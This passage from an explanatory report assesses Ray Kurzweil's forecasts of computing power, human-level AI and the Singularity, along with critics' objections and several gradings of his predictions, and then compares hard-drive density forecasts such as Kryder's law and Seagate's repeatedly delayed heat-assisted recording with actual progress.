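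V = c₁W

rate of growth of W = c₂V

Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which gives exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Kurzweil had no separate measure of knowledge, so the equations show only why growth might accelerate. The forecast comes from a curve that he fitted to the machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

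For 2000 this gives 2.5 billion, and for 2023 about 10¹⁶, or ten million billion.

Kurzweil accepts that nobody can predict which company or chip design will succeed. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he compares the industry to a gas, whose pressure physicists can predict without tracking individual molecules. The analogy makes his forecast look stronger than it is, because a gas contains vast numbers of molecules, while a few companies make the most advanced chips. But the overall trend has continued through wars and depressions, which supports the forecast better than the analogy does.

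Computing per dollar has grown fast since 2005, but more slowly than the formula implies. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, a doubling roughly every 16 months. The formula gives an increase of about 220,000 times by 2023. He told Bessemer that the best machine performed 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. The formula gives about 80 times that for 2023 and reaches his figure in 2017. The comparison is rough, partly because his forecast assumed a simple kind of calculation suited to neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on brain cells.

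### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to turn the curve into a date. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the 2005 book he used 10¹⁶, his estimate of what a computer would need to reproduce the functions of every brain region. He noted that some estimates were 100 times lower. Simulating each neuron and connection in detail would need about 10¹⁹, or 1,000 times the figure he used.

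The formula reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 at the end of 2022, which the appendix rounds to 2023. Kurzweil gave the date as 2020 in the question-and-answer piece from the same year as the appendix.

Kurzweil argued that even very large errors in the brain estimate would move the date by only a few years. An error of 1,000 times amounts to about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the delay is about ten times the doubling time:

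| Growth in computing per dollar | Delay if a brain needs 1,000 times more computing |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's accelerating formula | 8.6 years (from late 2022 to mid-2031) |
| Doubling every year | 10 years |
| Doubling every 16 months, as from 2005 to 2023 | 13 years |
| Doubling every two years | 20 years |

Kurzweil was right that fast growth in computing makes the date fairly insensitive to the estimate of how much computing the brain needs. If the brain needs 1,000 times less than estimated, the formula gives 2013 instead.

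Kurzweil's date depends just as much on the price he chose, $1,000, which is roughly the cost of a personal computer. An AI company can spend a billion dollars, which buys a million times as much computing. If computing per dollar doubles annually, it would take 20 years for $1,000 to buy that much. At the 2023 price, 10¹⁶ calculations per second cost about $77,000. The year in which $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing is therefore a poor guide to when a large company could build human-level AI.

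### The allowance for software

Kurzweil has always said that hardware is not enough, and he allowed several more years for software. In 2005 he expected that software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. He observed that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that researchers quickly turned the data into working models of brain regions. He expected good models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and both the hardware and the software for human-level AI by the end of that decade. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) puts the stake at $20,000.

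AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the book's argument, points out that Kurzweil never converts progress in brain scanning into years or compares it with progress in hardware. The resolution of scans can double every year without scientists' understanding of the brain doubling too. So although his date for human-level AI looks calculated, it depends on his judgment that human-level AI will arrive six to nine years after cheap hardware.

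### The calculation behind 2045

For the Singularity, Kurzweil compared the computing power that the world would produce in a year with the power of all human brains. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, the main steps are:

1. Ten billion people with 10¹⁶ calculations per second each have 10²⁶ in total.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. The world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing, enough for 10⁹ purchases of $1,000.
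4. Each year's new computers will therefore perform 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the human total.

The multiplication is correct, but the book's formula does not reach 10²⁶ for $1,000 until 2049. For 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would make the new machines 24 million times as powerful as all human brains. If computing per dollar kept doubling every 16 months from its 2023 level, new machines would not be a billion times as powerful as all human brains until the mid-2070s.

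Kurzweil also had to decide how much computing counts as a Singularity. By his figures, the machines produced in a single year would match the capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s, but he judged that this would not change life profoundly enough. AI Impacts see no clear reason why a billion times that capacity would be the turning point when the earlier milestone was not. Some growth equations in the appendix reach infinity at a definite time, but Kurzweil rejects them because matter and energy are finite, so his date does not come from a point where the mathematics breaks down.

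His definition of the Singularity has since become less demanding. The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him saying people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold. The 2024 book describes a millionfold increase, also by 2045. With annual doubling, a target 1,000 times lower should arrive ten years sooner, so he has kept the date by lowering the target.

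### Allen and Greaves on complexity

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's argument about software. They argued that software for human-level AI would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to copy a brain, or an equivalent built from scratch. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen thought the necessary understanding was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration in science. He and Greaves expected progress to slow instead, because each discovery about a complicated natural system tends to reveal more that needs explaining, an effect they called the "complexity brake".

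Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as they suggested, because the genome that specifies it fits into about 50 million bytes once repetition is removed. Much of the brain repeats the same patterns of cells many times. The genome's size limits how much information the design contains, but it doesn't show that scientists can work out the design quickly. A short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and biologists have had the human genome for more than twenty years without being able to work out from it how the brain works.

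Developers of today's AI avoided this dispute by training large neural networks on text and other data, which is closest to the third route, building from scratch. Kurzweil had mentioned a similar possibility in 2001, when he wrote that neural networks and other methods might learn by reading the world's books and magazines, though he found brain reverse-engineering more compelling. By 2024 he was telling Bessemer that AI had enough computing power and that data was the main shortage. He had kept the 2029 date but changed how he expected AI to reach human level.

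The complexity brake may still apply to AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a dispute in late 2026 over whether AI can rapidly improve itself. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, as Allen and Greaves would expect. But the evaluation group METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress at the AI company Anthropic. Both can be true, since AI may speed up research while new ideas become harder to find. The Singularity depends on which effect is stronger over the next two decades.

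### Modis on S-curves and milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis objected that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Early on, an S-curve is almost impossible to distinguish from an exponential. When a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below the exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, the gap is only 1%, too small to see in data on old computers. A quantity that has doubled every year up to that point will reach half its ceiling less than seven years later.

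Kurzweil agrees that each computing method follows an S-curve but argues that a new method takes over before growth stops. He counted at least four such replacements and did not expect the limits of matter and energy to stop growth this century. Four replacements are good evidence that a fifth is possible, but too few to show that a new method will always arrive in time.

Modis also knew the weaknesses of the historical data, because he had compiled some of it. To show that change has been accelerating since life began, Kurzweil plotted the gaps between milestones such as the first cells, the first humans and the invention of writing. One of his sources was Modis's combined list of milestones. Modis found that an S-curve also fitted the list, with change fastest near the end of the twentieth century and slower afterwards.

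Critics charged that Kurzweil had picked convenient milestones. He responded by using 15 lists from different compilers, all of which showed acceleration. This rules out a list tailored to his theory, but the compilers could still share a bias. People know far more about the last thousand years than about any thousand years of the Stone Age, so any list will have more milestones near the present. The milestones are weak evidence for either man's curve, and the 2029 date does not depend on them.

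### Quiggin on what cheap computing changes

In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) took the computing trend seriously but doubted that it would transform everything else. He thought technological change outside computing and communications had become very slow. He complained that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, as long as a book would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day.

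His main argument concerns the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning how much more of it people buy when its price falls. With an elasticity of exactly 1, people buy twice as much when the price halves, so total spending stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.2, each halving of the price raises spending by about 15%, and ten halvings quadruple it. With an elasticity of 0.8, ten halvings cut spending to a quarter. At 1.2, computing could take over the economy and make it grow extremely fast, while at 0.8 it would become nearly free and matter less and less to growth.

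Quiggin also observed that exponentially cheaper computing brings only steady progress on some problems, such as weather forecasting, because steady improvement on them requires exponentially more computing. This is a serious problem for the 2045 calculation, which equates a billion times as much computing with a billion times as much intelligence.

Tyler Emerson replied in the comments that Kurzweil had a century of data, so the burden of proof lay with anyone who expected the trend to stop. This argument addresses doubts about hardware but not about demand. Kurzweil's answer in *A singularity q + a* is that information technology will eventually underlie everything of value, but this assumes the spread that Quiggin questioned.

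Quiggin (2026) republished the review in October as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle joking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. The joke doesn't fit Kurzweil, whose date for the Singularity was 40 years away in 2005 and is now 19 years away. When Quiggin posted the review again in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he thought it slightly more likely that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely untouched, but added that nobody could be sure.

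### Kurzweil's current dates

Kurzweil still expects human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from September 2026. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he describes merging with AI as a natural extension of what people are, but gives no date.

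Kurzweil told Bessemer in 2024 that his 2029 date was turning out to be pessimistic. He recalled that AI experts at a Stanford conference, held in response to his 1999 forecast, had expected human-level AI to take a hundred years. He also conceded that the Turing test is poorly defined, and said he would count it as passed only when most people agreed that it had been. AI has since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, so his date already looks far better than the experts'.

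Kurzweil has pushed his forecast for ageing back by three years. In 2024 he expected that by 2029 medicine would add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for each year that passed. In 2026 he gave the date as 2032, according to The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*.

### Where the biases could enter

Kurzweil took an outside view in his hardware forecast, using a century of computers as his reference class. The forecast is less prone to the planning fallacy than most AI forecasts because it does not depend on a plan for any particular chip. But he drew his general law largely from technologies that had improved quickly. The record should also include Quiggin's examples of cars and shipping. Leaving out such cases resembles the practice, criticised by Rogers, of studying only successful innovations.

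The software forecast takes an inside view. Like the students who described their plans and seldom mentioned obstacles, Kurzweil described how better scans would lead to brain models and the models to AI. He knew the danger, having written in 2001 that people expect too much in the short term because they leave out necessary details. The planning fallacy in its narrow sense fits him only loosely, because he was predicting the work of a whole field rather than his own. The brain models he expected by the mid-2020s do not exist, but human-level AI may still arrive by 2029, as he predicted, because developers found another route.

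Pro-innovation bias is easiest to see in Kurzweil's forecasts of how people will use the technology. He told Bessemer that people would be able to connect their brains to AI in the early 2030s. He compared saying they wouldn't want this to saying they wouldn't want to use a phone. This comparison treats every refusal as temporary, although brain surgery or robots in the bloodstream carry risks that a phone does not.

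The interviewer also objected that medical discoveries take about 19 years to reach patients. Kurzweil called that figure outdated and cited Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, which the company designed in two days and released within ten months. Even in this exceptionally fast case, nearly all of the time was spent on work after the design.

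## How accurate Kurzweil's predictions have been

It is too early to grade Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI and the Singularity, but *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also described everyday life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. People who have checked his predictions against events have given him scores ranging from 7% to 94%.

### The gradings

Kurzweil has graded his own predictions twice. In January 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum, he told a blogger that the book contained 108 predictions for 2009 and that 102 of them were correct or nearly so. By October he counted 147, and in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) he rated 115 of them "entirely correct", 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or so.

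Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on the collection of AI dates, was dissatisfied with existing ratings and recruited volunteers to make new ones. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers made 531 judgments on a five-point scale from true to false. Another group from a website that awarded points for volunteering graded the same list more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 people made 3,078 judgments.

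The programmer Dan Luu gave the lowest score. In 2022 he graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and accepted 4 out of 59 as correct.

| Grading | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% entirely or essentially correct | 3% wrong or ten years off |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% entirely or essentially correct | 2% |
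| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| Website volunteers, 2013 | Nearly the same list | 30% true or weakly true | 57% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true | 65% false or weakly false |
| Luu, 2022 | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% | 93% |

Luu wanted to learn which methods of prediction work, so he graded other futurists as well. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. All three scores are low, and Kurzweil's 7% falls between the other two. Because Luu applied similarly strict standards to all three, this comparison is more informative than Kurzweil's score alone.

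Luu found much better records among people who knew their subject in depth. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 50% on predictions about computing, mostly looking five to ten years ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against other people's rash claims. But Luu had picked the successful forecasters from memory. Their records also don't show that someone describing the whole of society twenty years ahead could have done much better than Kurzweil.

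### Why the scores differ

The graders counted different things. Kurzweil's total rose from 108 to 147 predictions within a year, though the book had not changed. Four of the predictions he marked correct concerned portable reading and navigation aids for blind people, and he supported all four with the same product, made by his own company, so they were not independent successes. The product is still evidence against the planning fallacy, since Kurzweil had predicted something his own firm would build, and it arrived a year early. Luu often did not grade Kurzweil's own wording, because his list consisted of short summaries from several books.

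Splitting sentences into separate statements also changes the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements. A volunteer who marked the first false and the second true gave Kurzweil one out of two, but a grader who required the whole sentence to be true would give him zero. One reader who required every part of a prediction to hold would have scored Kurzweil at 10–20%, where Armstrong gave him more than 50%.

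Assessments also differ in how late a prediction can come true and still count as correct. Kurzweil expected the best supercomputers to reach 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009. He called this prediction essentially correct because IBM was building such a machine, due to start work in 2012. *Assessing Kurzweil* allowed two extra years, which makes the prediction false. The 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years, which makes the prediction correct.

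None of these gradings gave less credit for easy predictions. Armstrong told his volunteers not to mark predictions down for being trivial, and Kurzweil took credit for predicting that the United States would still be the leading military power. Luu observed that the few predictions he accepted were mostly safe, such as the prediction that the world economy would not collapse. In 1990, Kurzweil predicted that people would use portable computers to reach international information networks. This is his most admired early forecast, but it was less original than it sounds. According to IEEE Spectrum, by 1987 the French were already using nearly three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

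Discounting easy predictions fairly would require knowing what other people expected in 1999. As a partial substitute, Armstrong asked volunteers whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. He also told them not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when his wording was vague.

About 12% of the judgments in the 2019 results were a plain "true", and Luu also objected to people reading this as 12% of the statements. When he averaged the ratings for each statement, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". This is a fair correction, but averaging also distorts the results, because a few dissenters can pull a statement away from either end of the scale. It lowers the share of plain "false" results too, from 50% of judgments to 30% of statements (32 of 105). The pooled figures are better than Luu suggests, since 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every statement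 and supplied about four-fifths of the judgments.

### Three predictions under different rules

The table applies the different rules to three of the predictions for 2009. The middle column gives the likely verdict of someone following Armstrong's instructions, not the actual votes.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil | Armstrong's instructions | Luu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers with sharp displays range from the size of rings, pins and credit cards to thin books | Essentially correct | Weakly true or weakly false | Wrong |
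| People commonly use telephones that translate between many pairs of languages | Essentially correct | False or weakly false | Wrong |
| People use glasses that project computer images onto the retina | Correct | Weakly false | Wrong |

Luu rejected the first prediction because it required computers in all the sizes it listed, and only the book-sized ones existed. Kurzweil pointed to small music players and a computer worn on the wrist.

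To defend his 1999 prediction that translating telephones would be "commonly used", Kurzweil cited smartphone apps that appeared in 2009 and covered a few languages. He argued that "commonly used" did not mean ubiquitous. Luu thought that such translation was basically hopeless in 2010. Allowing two extra years, as Armstrong did, would have helped the prediction a little, but few people who read "commonly used" at the time would have pictured a new app for travellers.

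The retinal glasses existed, and some military units used them. Kurzweil noted that he had never said they would be common. Luu replied that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so on that reading the prediction contained hardly anything new.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a prediction counts as correct once the technology is available or only once it is widely used. Kurzweil often accepted a product on sale, or even a prototype, as proof that people were using the technology. He marked his prediction of "walking machines" for paraplegic people correct largely because of the iBot, a wheelchair that climbs stairs, though he conceded that it was not widely used. This resembles pro-innovation bias, but it affects the grading as well as the forecast.

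### Misses by field

A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. The reader's examples were speech recognition, live captions and translation apps, which had all become good only in the previous few years.

The predictions for 2009 don't fit this pattern. Language software was one of Kurzweil's weaker subjects that year, even by his own generous standards. His report lists 26 predictions about computers themselves, and he gave only four of them his lower mark of "partially correct". Two of the four were about language software. He had predicted that people would dictate most text and that they would routinely do business with talking computer characters. The other two were about tiny speakers and molecular machines. He gave the same mark to his prediction about captioning devices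 for deaf people.

The pattern fits 2019 better. At least three of the predictions Luu accepted were about speech, captions or translation, although he thought the one about translation was too vague to mean much. The hardware predictions included carbon nanotube chips, which had not replaced silicon, and displays in contact lenses. Armstrong's volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false. Armstrong singled out virtual reality as a subject on which Kurzweil had done badly.

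But "software" and "hardware" are crude categories. Kurzweil was roughly right that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009, if one counts the peak speed of a graphics card. His hardware forecasts went wrong mainly when they required new materials or wearable devices, and his software forecasts went wrong when the software had to control a physical machine such as a car or a household robot.

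Biology was Kurzweil's worst field. He expected life expectancy to be over 100 by 2019, but the blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) gives the US figure as 78.9 years. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within ten years the annual gain would exceed a year. Luu found that the true rise was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil now expects the one-year gain in 2032, so in 25 years his predicted date has moved 21 years later.

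### Late or wrong

Kurzweil argues that critics should distinguish a prediction that is a few years late from one that never comes true. By late 2026, some of his best-known predictions for 2019 stood as follows:

| Prediction for 2019 | Position in late 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Computers make their own art and music | True since image generators spread in 2022 and song generators in 2023–24 | 3–5 years |
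| People begin to have deep relationships with artificial personalities | True by about 2023, arguably earlier | 0–4 years |
| A $4,000 computer (in 1999 dollars) performs 20 quadrillion calculations per second | Not yet, on Kurzweil's price figures | About 10 years |
| Most meetings and teaching take place remotely | True for a time during the pandemic, then false again | Not lasting |
| Computers do most of the driving | False, though driverless taxis run in some cities | Over 7 years |
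| Nanotube chips are the main form of computing hardware | False | Over 7 years |
| Life expectancy exceeds 100 | False | Over 7 years |

The ten-year delay for the $4,000 computer is calculated from the price that Kurzweil gave Bessemer. In 2023, $4,000 in 1999 money was worth about $7,300, which bought roughly 9.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about a twentieth of the target. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, the same inflation-adjusted sum will buy the target amount around 2029.

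Armstrong suggested checking the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was consistently ten years early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he expects. So far no single correction fits, since computer art arrived within five years of the predicted date, while the longer lifespans he predicted are barely closer. Some predictions were also wrong about the method, such as driverless cars, which rely mainly on their own sensors and not on the intelligent roads he described.

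Most of his dates were too early, but he correctly forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997. Counting late predictions as correct also favours him over time because, as Armstrong noted, many of them will stay true once they become true. The 30% rule limits the delay to six years for a twenty-year forecast. Under that rule, only the predictions about art and relationships in the table succeed.

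### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's best-known open forecast is the subject of his bet with Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules, which are much stricter than those of most experiments:

1. Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with one computer and three people.
2. Each judge decides whether each of the four is human, and the computer must fool at least two of the judges.
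3. Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

The computer must meet both conditions. The ranking condition is hard to meet, because even a machine that judges could not tell from a person would sometimes rank too low by chance.

A chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

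Later results are stronger. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then choose the human. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose GPT-4o, which did not have that instruction, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. The persona instruction may therefore matter a great deal, although the two models also differ in ability.

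In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Alan Turing's original instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the machine for a human. They used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) notes that earlier passes came from tests in English with American participants and an elaborate prompt. It reports that a model has now passed in Finnish too.

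None of these experiments settles the bet, since fooling an ordinary participant for five minutes is much easier than fooling a chosen judge for two hours. But they make Kurzweil's side look far stronger than it did in 2002. Barnett (2020) put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and at one count 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

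Kurzweil has said that if a machine first passes the Turing test in 2033, he will lose the money but his vision will still be essentially correct. His reason is that Kapor really thinks the forecast is wrong by decades or centuries. Nine years' leeway would be normal for a thirty-year forecast under the 30% rule. But Kapor bet only that no machine would pass by 2029, so a first pass in 2033 would make Kapor's prediction correct as written.

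### Forecasters who expected a century

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029. The AI experts who, as he recalls, put it a hundred years away were in effect predicting about 2099. His date will have been closer if human-level AI arrives before 2064, the midpoint between the two. If errors are instead measured by the ratio between the predicted and actual waits, the cutoff is about 2054. In a forecast listed beside Barnett's question, Metaculus users put the chance of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040 at 96%. If parity arrives by then, Kurzweil's date will have been closer than the experts' on both measures.

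This comparison favours Kurzweil because it relies on his own memory of one conference. Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' dates contradicted one another, so one of the dates was bound to be close. To his credit, Kurzweil published his date in 1999 and has not changed it.

Other sceptics are harder to grade because they made a different kind of claim. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines Kurzweil alongside critics such as the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, a claim that no arrival date for AI could prove right or wrong.

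Rejecting all 105 of Kurzweil's statements about the details of life in 2019 would have been more accurate than accepting them. Blanket rejection would have agreed with 65% of the volunteers' judgments, while his predictions agreed with 24%. But it would also have meant rejecting his forecasts about computer-made art and artificial companions, which came true within a few years.

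## Physical limits and forecasts of data storage

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns depends on new methods taking over from old ones soon enough to keep progress accelerating. Data storage is a good test of this because physicists understand its limits and manufacturers publish the capacities of their drives. In hard drives, a new method took over about fifteen years later than its developer had forecast.

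### Kryder's law and the forecast for 2020

Engineers measure progress in hard drives by areal density, the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk. In 2005, Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* named the rapid growth in density after Mark Kryder, chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate. Kryder's law is a trend, not a physical law. By 2005, density had risen from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion. The latest thousandfold increase had taken about 15 years, a growth rate of roughly 58% a year, which is faster than Moore's law.

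In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) examined whether newer kinds of memory could displace hard drives by 2020. They assumed that the storage density of hard drives would keep growing by about 40% a year, close to its pace at the time. At that rate, a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40.

*What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news feature about the study, instead gives a capacity of 14 TB, which better fits the assumed growth rate of 40% a year. At that rate, the 0.5 TB capacity of a typical 2009 drive would grow to 14.5 TB in ten years. Reaching 40 TB by 2020 would require growth of nearly 50% a year.

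Small differences in a growth rate become very large over a decade:

| Growth per year | Time to double | Increase after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | 9.5 years | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 times |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 29 times |

Density grew at the lowest rate in the table between 2009 and 2018, according to *The Future of Tape*, a presentation by IBM researcher Lantz (2024). Growth then slowed to 2.6% a year until 2023. By these figures, density roughly doubled between 2009 and 2020, while growth of 40% a year would have multiplied it by 40. Estimates vary with the products and years compared. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, by Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, puts growth at 14% a year over an eight-year period.

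The largest drives of 2020 held 18 to 20 TB, but they were full-size drives with about nine disks, so each disk held around 2 TB. Kryder and Kim's forecast implied 20 TB on a smaller disk.

The price forecast of $1 per TB was also far too low. Lauhoff and Shahidi's *Data Storage Trends* (2025) gives an average of $16 for 2024, and prices have risen since then. Sales figures for Western Digital, Seagate's main rival, work out to about $17.70 per TB for the quarter ending in October 2026, up from $13.80 a year earlier (ServerNews, *Western Digital увеличила квартальную выручку и прибыль в полтора раза*, in Russian).

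Kryder and Kim assumed the 40% to compare technologies, and they made equally generous assumptions about the alternatives. Their main conclusion, that hard drives would still be the cheapest of these technologies per terabyte in 2020, was correct.

### Why smaller bits stop working

A hard disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, all magnetised in the same direction. Fitting more bits onto the disk requires smaller patches, with either fewer grains or smaller ones.

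A bit stored on fewer grains is harder to read because the irregularities of individual grains average out less. The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is roughly 10 × log₁₀(number of grains). According to *Impact of intergrain spin transfer torques due to huge thermal gradients* (2017), the number of grains per bit has fallen from about 100 to about 10, which lowers the ratio by about 10 decibels, or a factor of ten.

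Smaller grains lose their state to heat. The standard formula for how long a grain keeps its direction is approximately:

average time before a grain flips = 10⁻⁹ seconds × e^(KV ÷ kT)

V is the grain's volume, K is how strongly its material resists a change of magnetic direction, and kT is the typical thermal energy at temperature T. If KV is 60 times kT, the grain keeps its direction for billions of years. Halving the volume lowers the ratio to 30, and the grain flips after about three hours.

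Engineers can compensate with a material that has a higher K, but writing on it requires a stronger magnetic field. Lantz reports that drives already produce the strongest fields that known materials allow. Engineers call this conflict between readability, stability and ease of writing the "trilemma" of magnetic recording.

Estimates of physical limits can also be wrong or apply only to one design. A Seagate graph in *Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009) marks an earlier supposed limit on density as "broken". In the same presentation, Anderson expected the recording method of the time to reach between 0.5 and 1 trillion bits per square inch before the industry needed a new one. By 2023, drives had reached 1.26 trillion. The engineers had therefore foreseen the limit, though they placed it slightly too low. Their larger mistake was to expect the next method to be ready in time.

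### The long wait for heat-assisted recording

That method was heat-assisted magnetic recording. Maruccia explains in *Seagate is now shipping HAMR disk drives holding up to 44TB* that a laser in the drive's head heats a tiny spot on the disk for less than a nanosecond. The heat makes the material easier to magnetise, and it becomes stable again as it cools. This lets a drive use a material that would otherwise be too difficult to write on.

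Seagate demonstrated heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) in 2002 and published a graph in 2008 showing it taking over starting in 2009, according to *Storage Roundup* (2025), a post on DSHR's Blog by the digital preservation specialist David Rosenthal. A 2016 post on the same blog records two later forecasts. Seagate launched its first high-volume version, with 30 TB drives, in January 2024, according to *Seagate Unveils Mozaic 3+ HDD Platform as HAMR Readies for Volume Ramp* (Ganesh, 2024).

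| Year of Seagate's forecast | Date forecast | Signed error, measured to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2009 | −15 years |
| 2013 | 2014 | −10 years |
| 2016 | 2017 | −7 years |

Each time, Seagate said the product was about a year away. It was forecasting its own project and knew it had missed earlier dates, so its forecasts fit the narrow definition of the planning fallacy more closely than most technology forecasts do. However, Seagate also had investors and customers to reassure, and its public announcements don't show what its engineers privately expected.

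Some of the delay may have had commercial causes. Rosenthal's *Even more bad news about disks* (DSHR's Blog, 2010) reported that Seagate thought it could build an 8 TB heat-assisted drive by about 2013 but couldn't make money selling it for $100, because most consumers no longer filled their drives. There were also serious technical problems, including, according to Lantz, confining the heat, the lifetime of the laser and the reliability of the disks.

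In the meantime, manufacturers raised capacity by adding disks. They filled drives with helium, which causes less turbulence than air and allows thinner disks. This let them fit nine or ten disks in a drive instead of about five. The case has little room for more, so this approach could not continue for long.

Progress has recently been faster. By March 2026, Seagate was producing ten-disk drives of up to 44 TB (4.4 TB per disk) for two large cloud companies, according to Blocks and Files' *Seagate HAMRs out production deal for 44TB Mozaic4+ drives with hyperscaler* (2026). Western Digital already sells 40 TB drives without heat-assisted recording and plans to ship its first heat-assisted drives in the first half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Western Digital Sees No Demand Slowdown, Discusses Supply Deals Through 2031*. In 2013, the forecast date for those first drives was 2016.

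iXBT's *Seagate расписала производство жёстких дисков на 2028 год* (2026) reports that Seagate has reached 8 TB per disk in the laboratory. Such demonstrations are good evidence that a density is possible but poor evidence of when it will go on sale. DSHR's Blog's *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025) notes that companies first demonstrated 2025's disk density in 2012. For magnetic tape, the gap between demonstration and sale was 16 years.

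### Later roadmaps

The industry kept making optimistic forecasts after growth had slowed. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) describes a 2014 roadmap that assumed growth of 30% a year and suggested 100 TB drives by 2025. The largest heat-assisted drives in 2025 held 36 TB. IT Brew's *IEEE roadmap predicts 60 terabyte hard drives by 2028* (2024) reports a 2024 forecast of 40 TB for 2025, which was much closer but looked only a year ahead.

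Lauhoff and Shahidi compared recent growth in density with the growth that industry roadmaps promised:

| Medium | Growth per year since 2012 | Growth per year in roadmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Flash memory | 33% | 43% |
| Hard disk | 8% | 15% |
| Tape | 27% | 28% |

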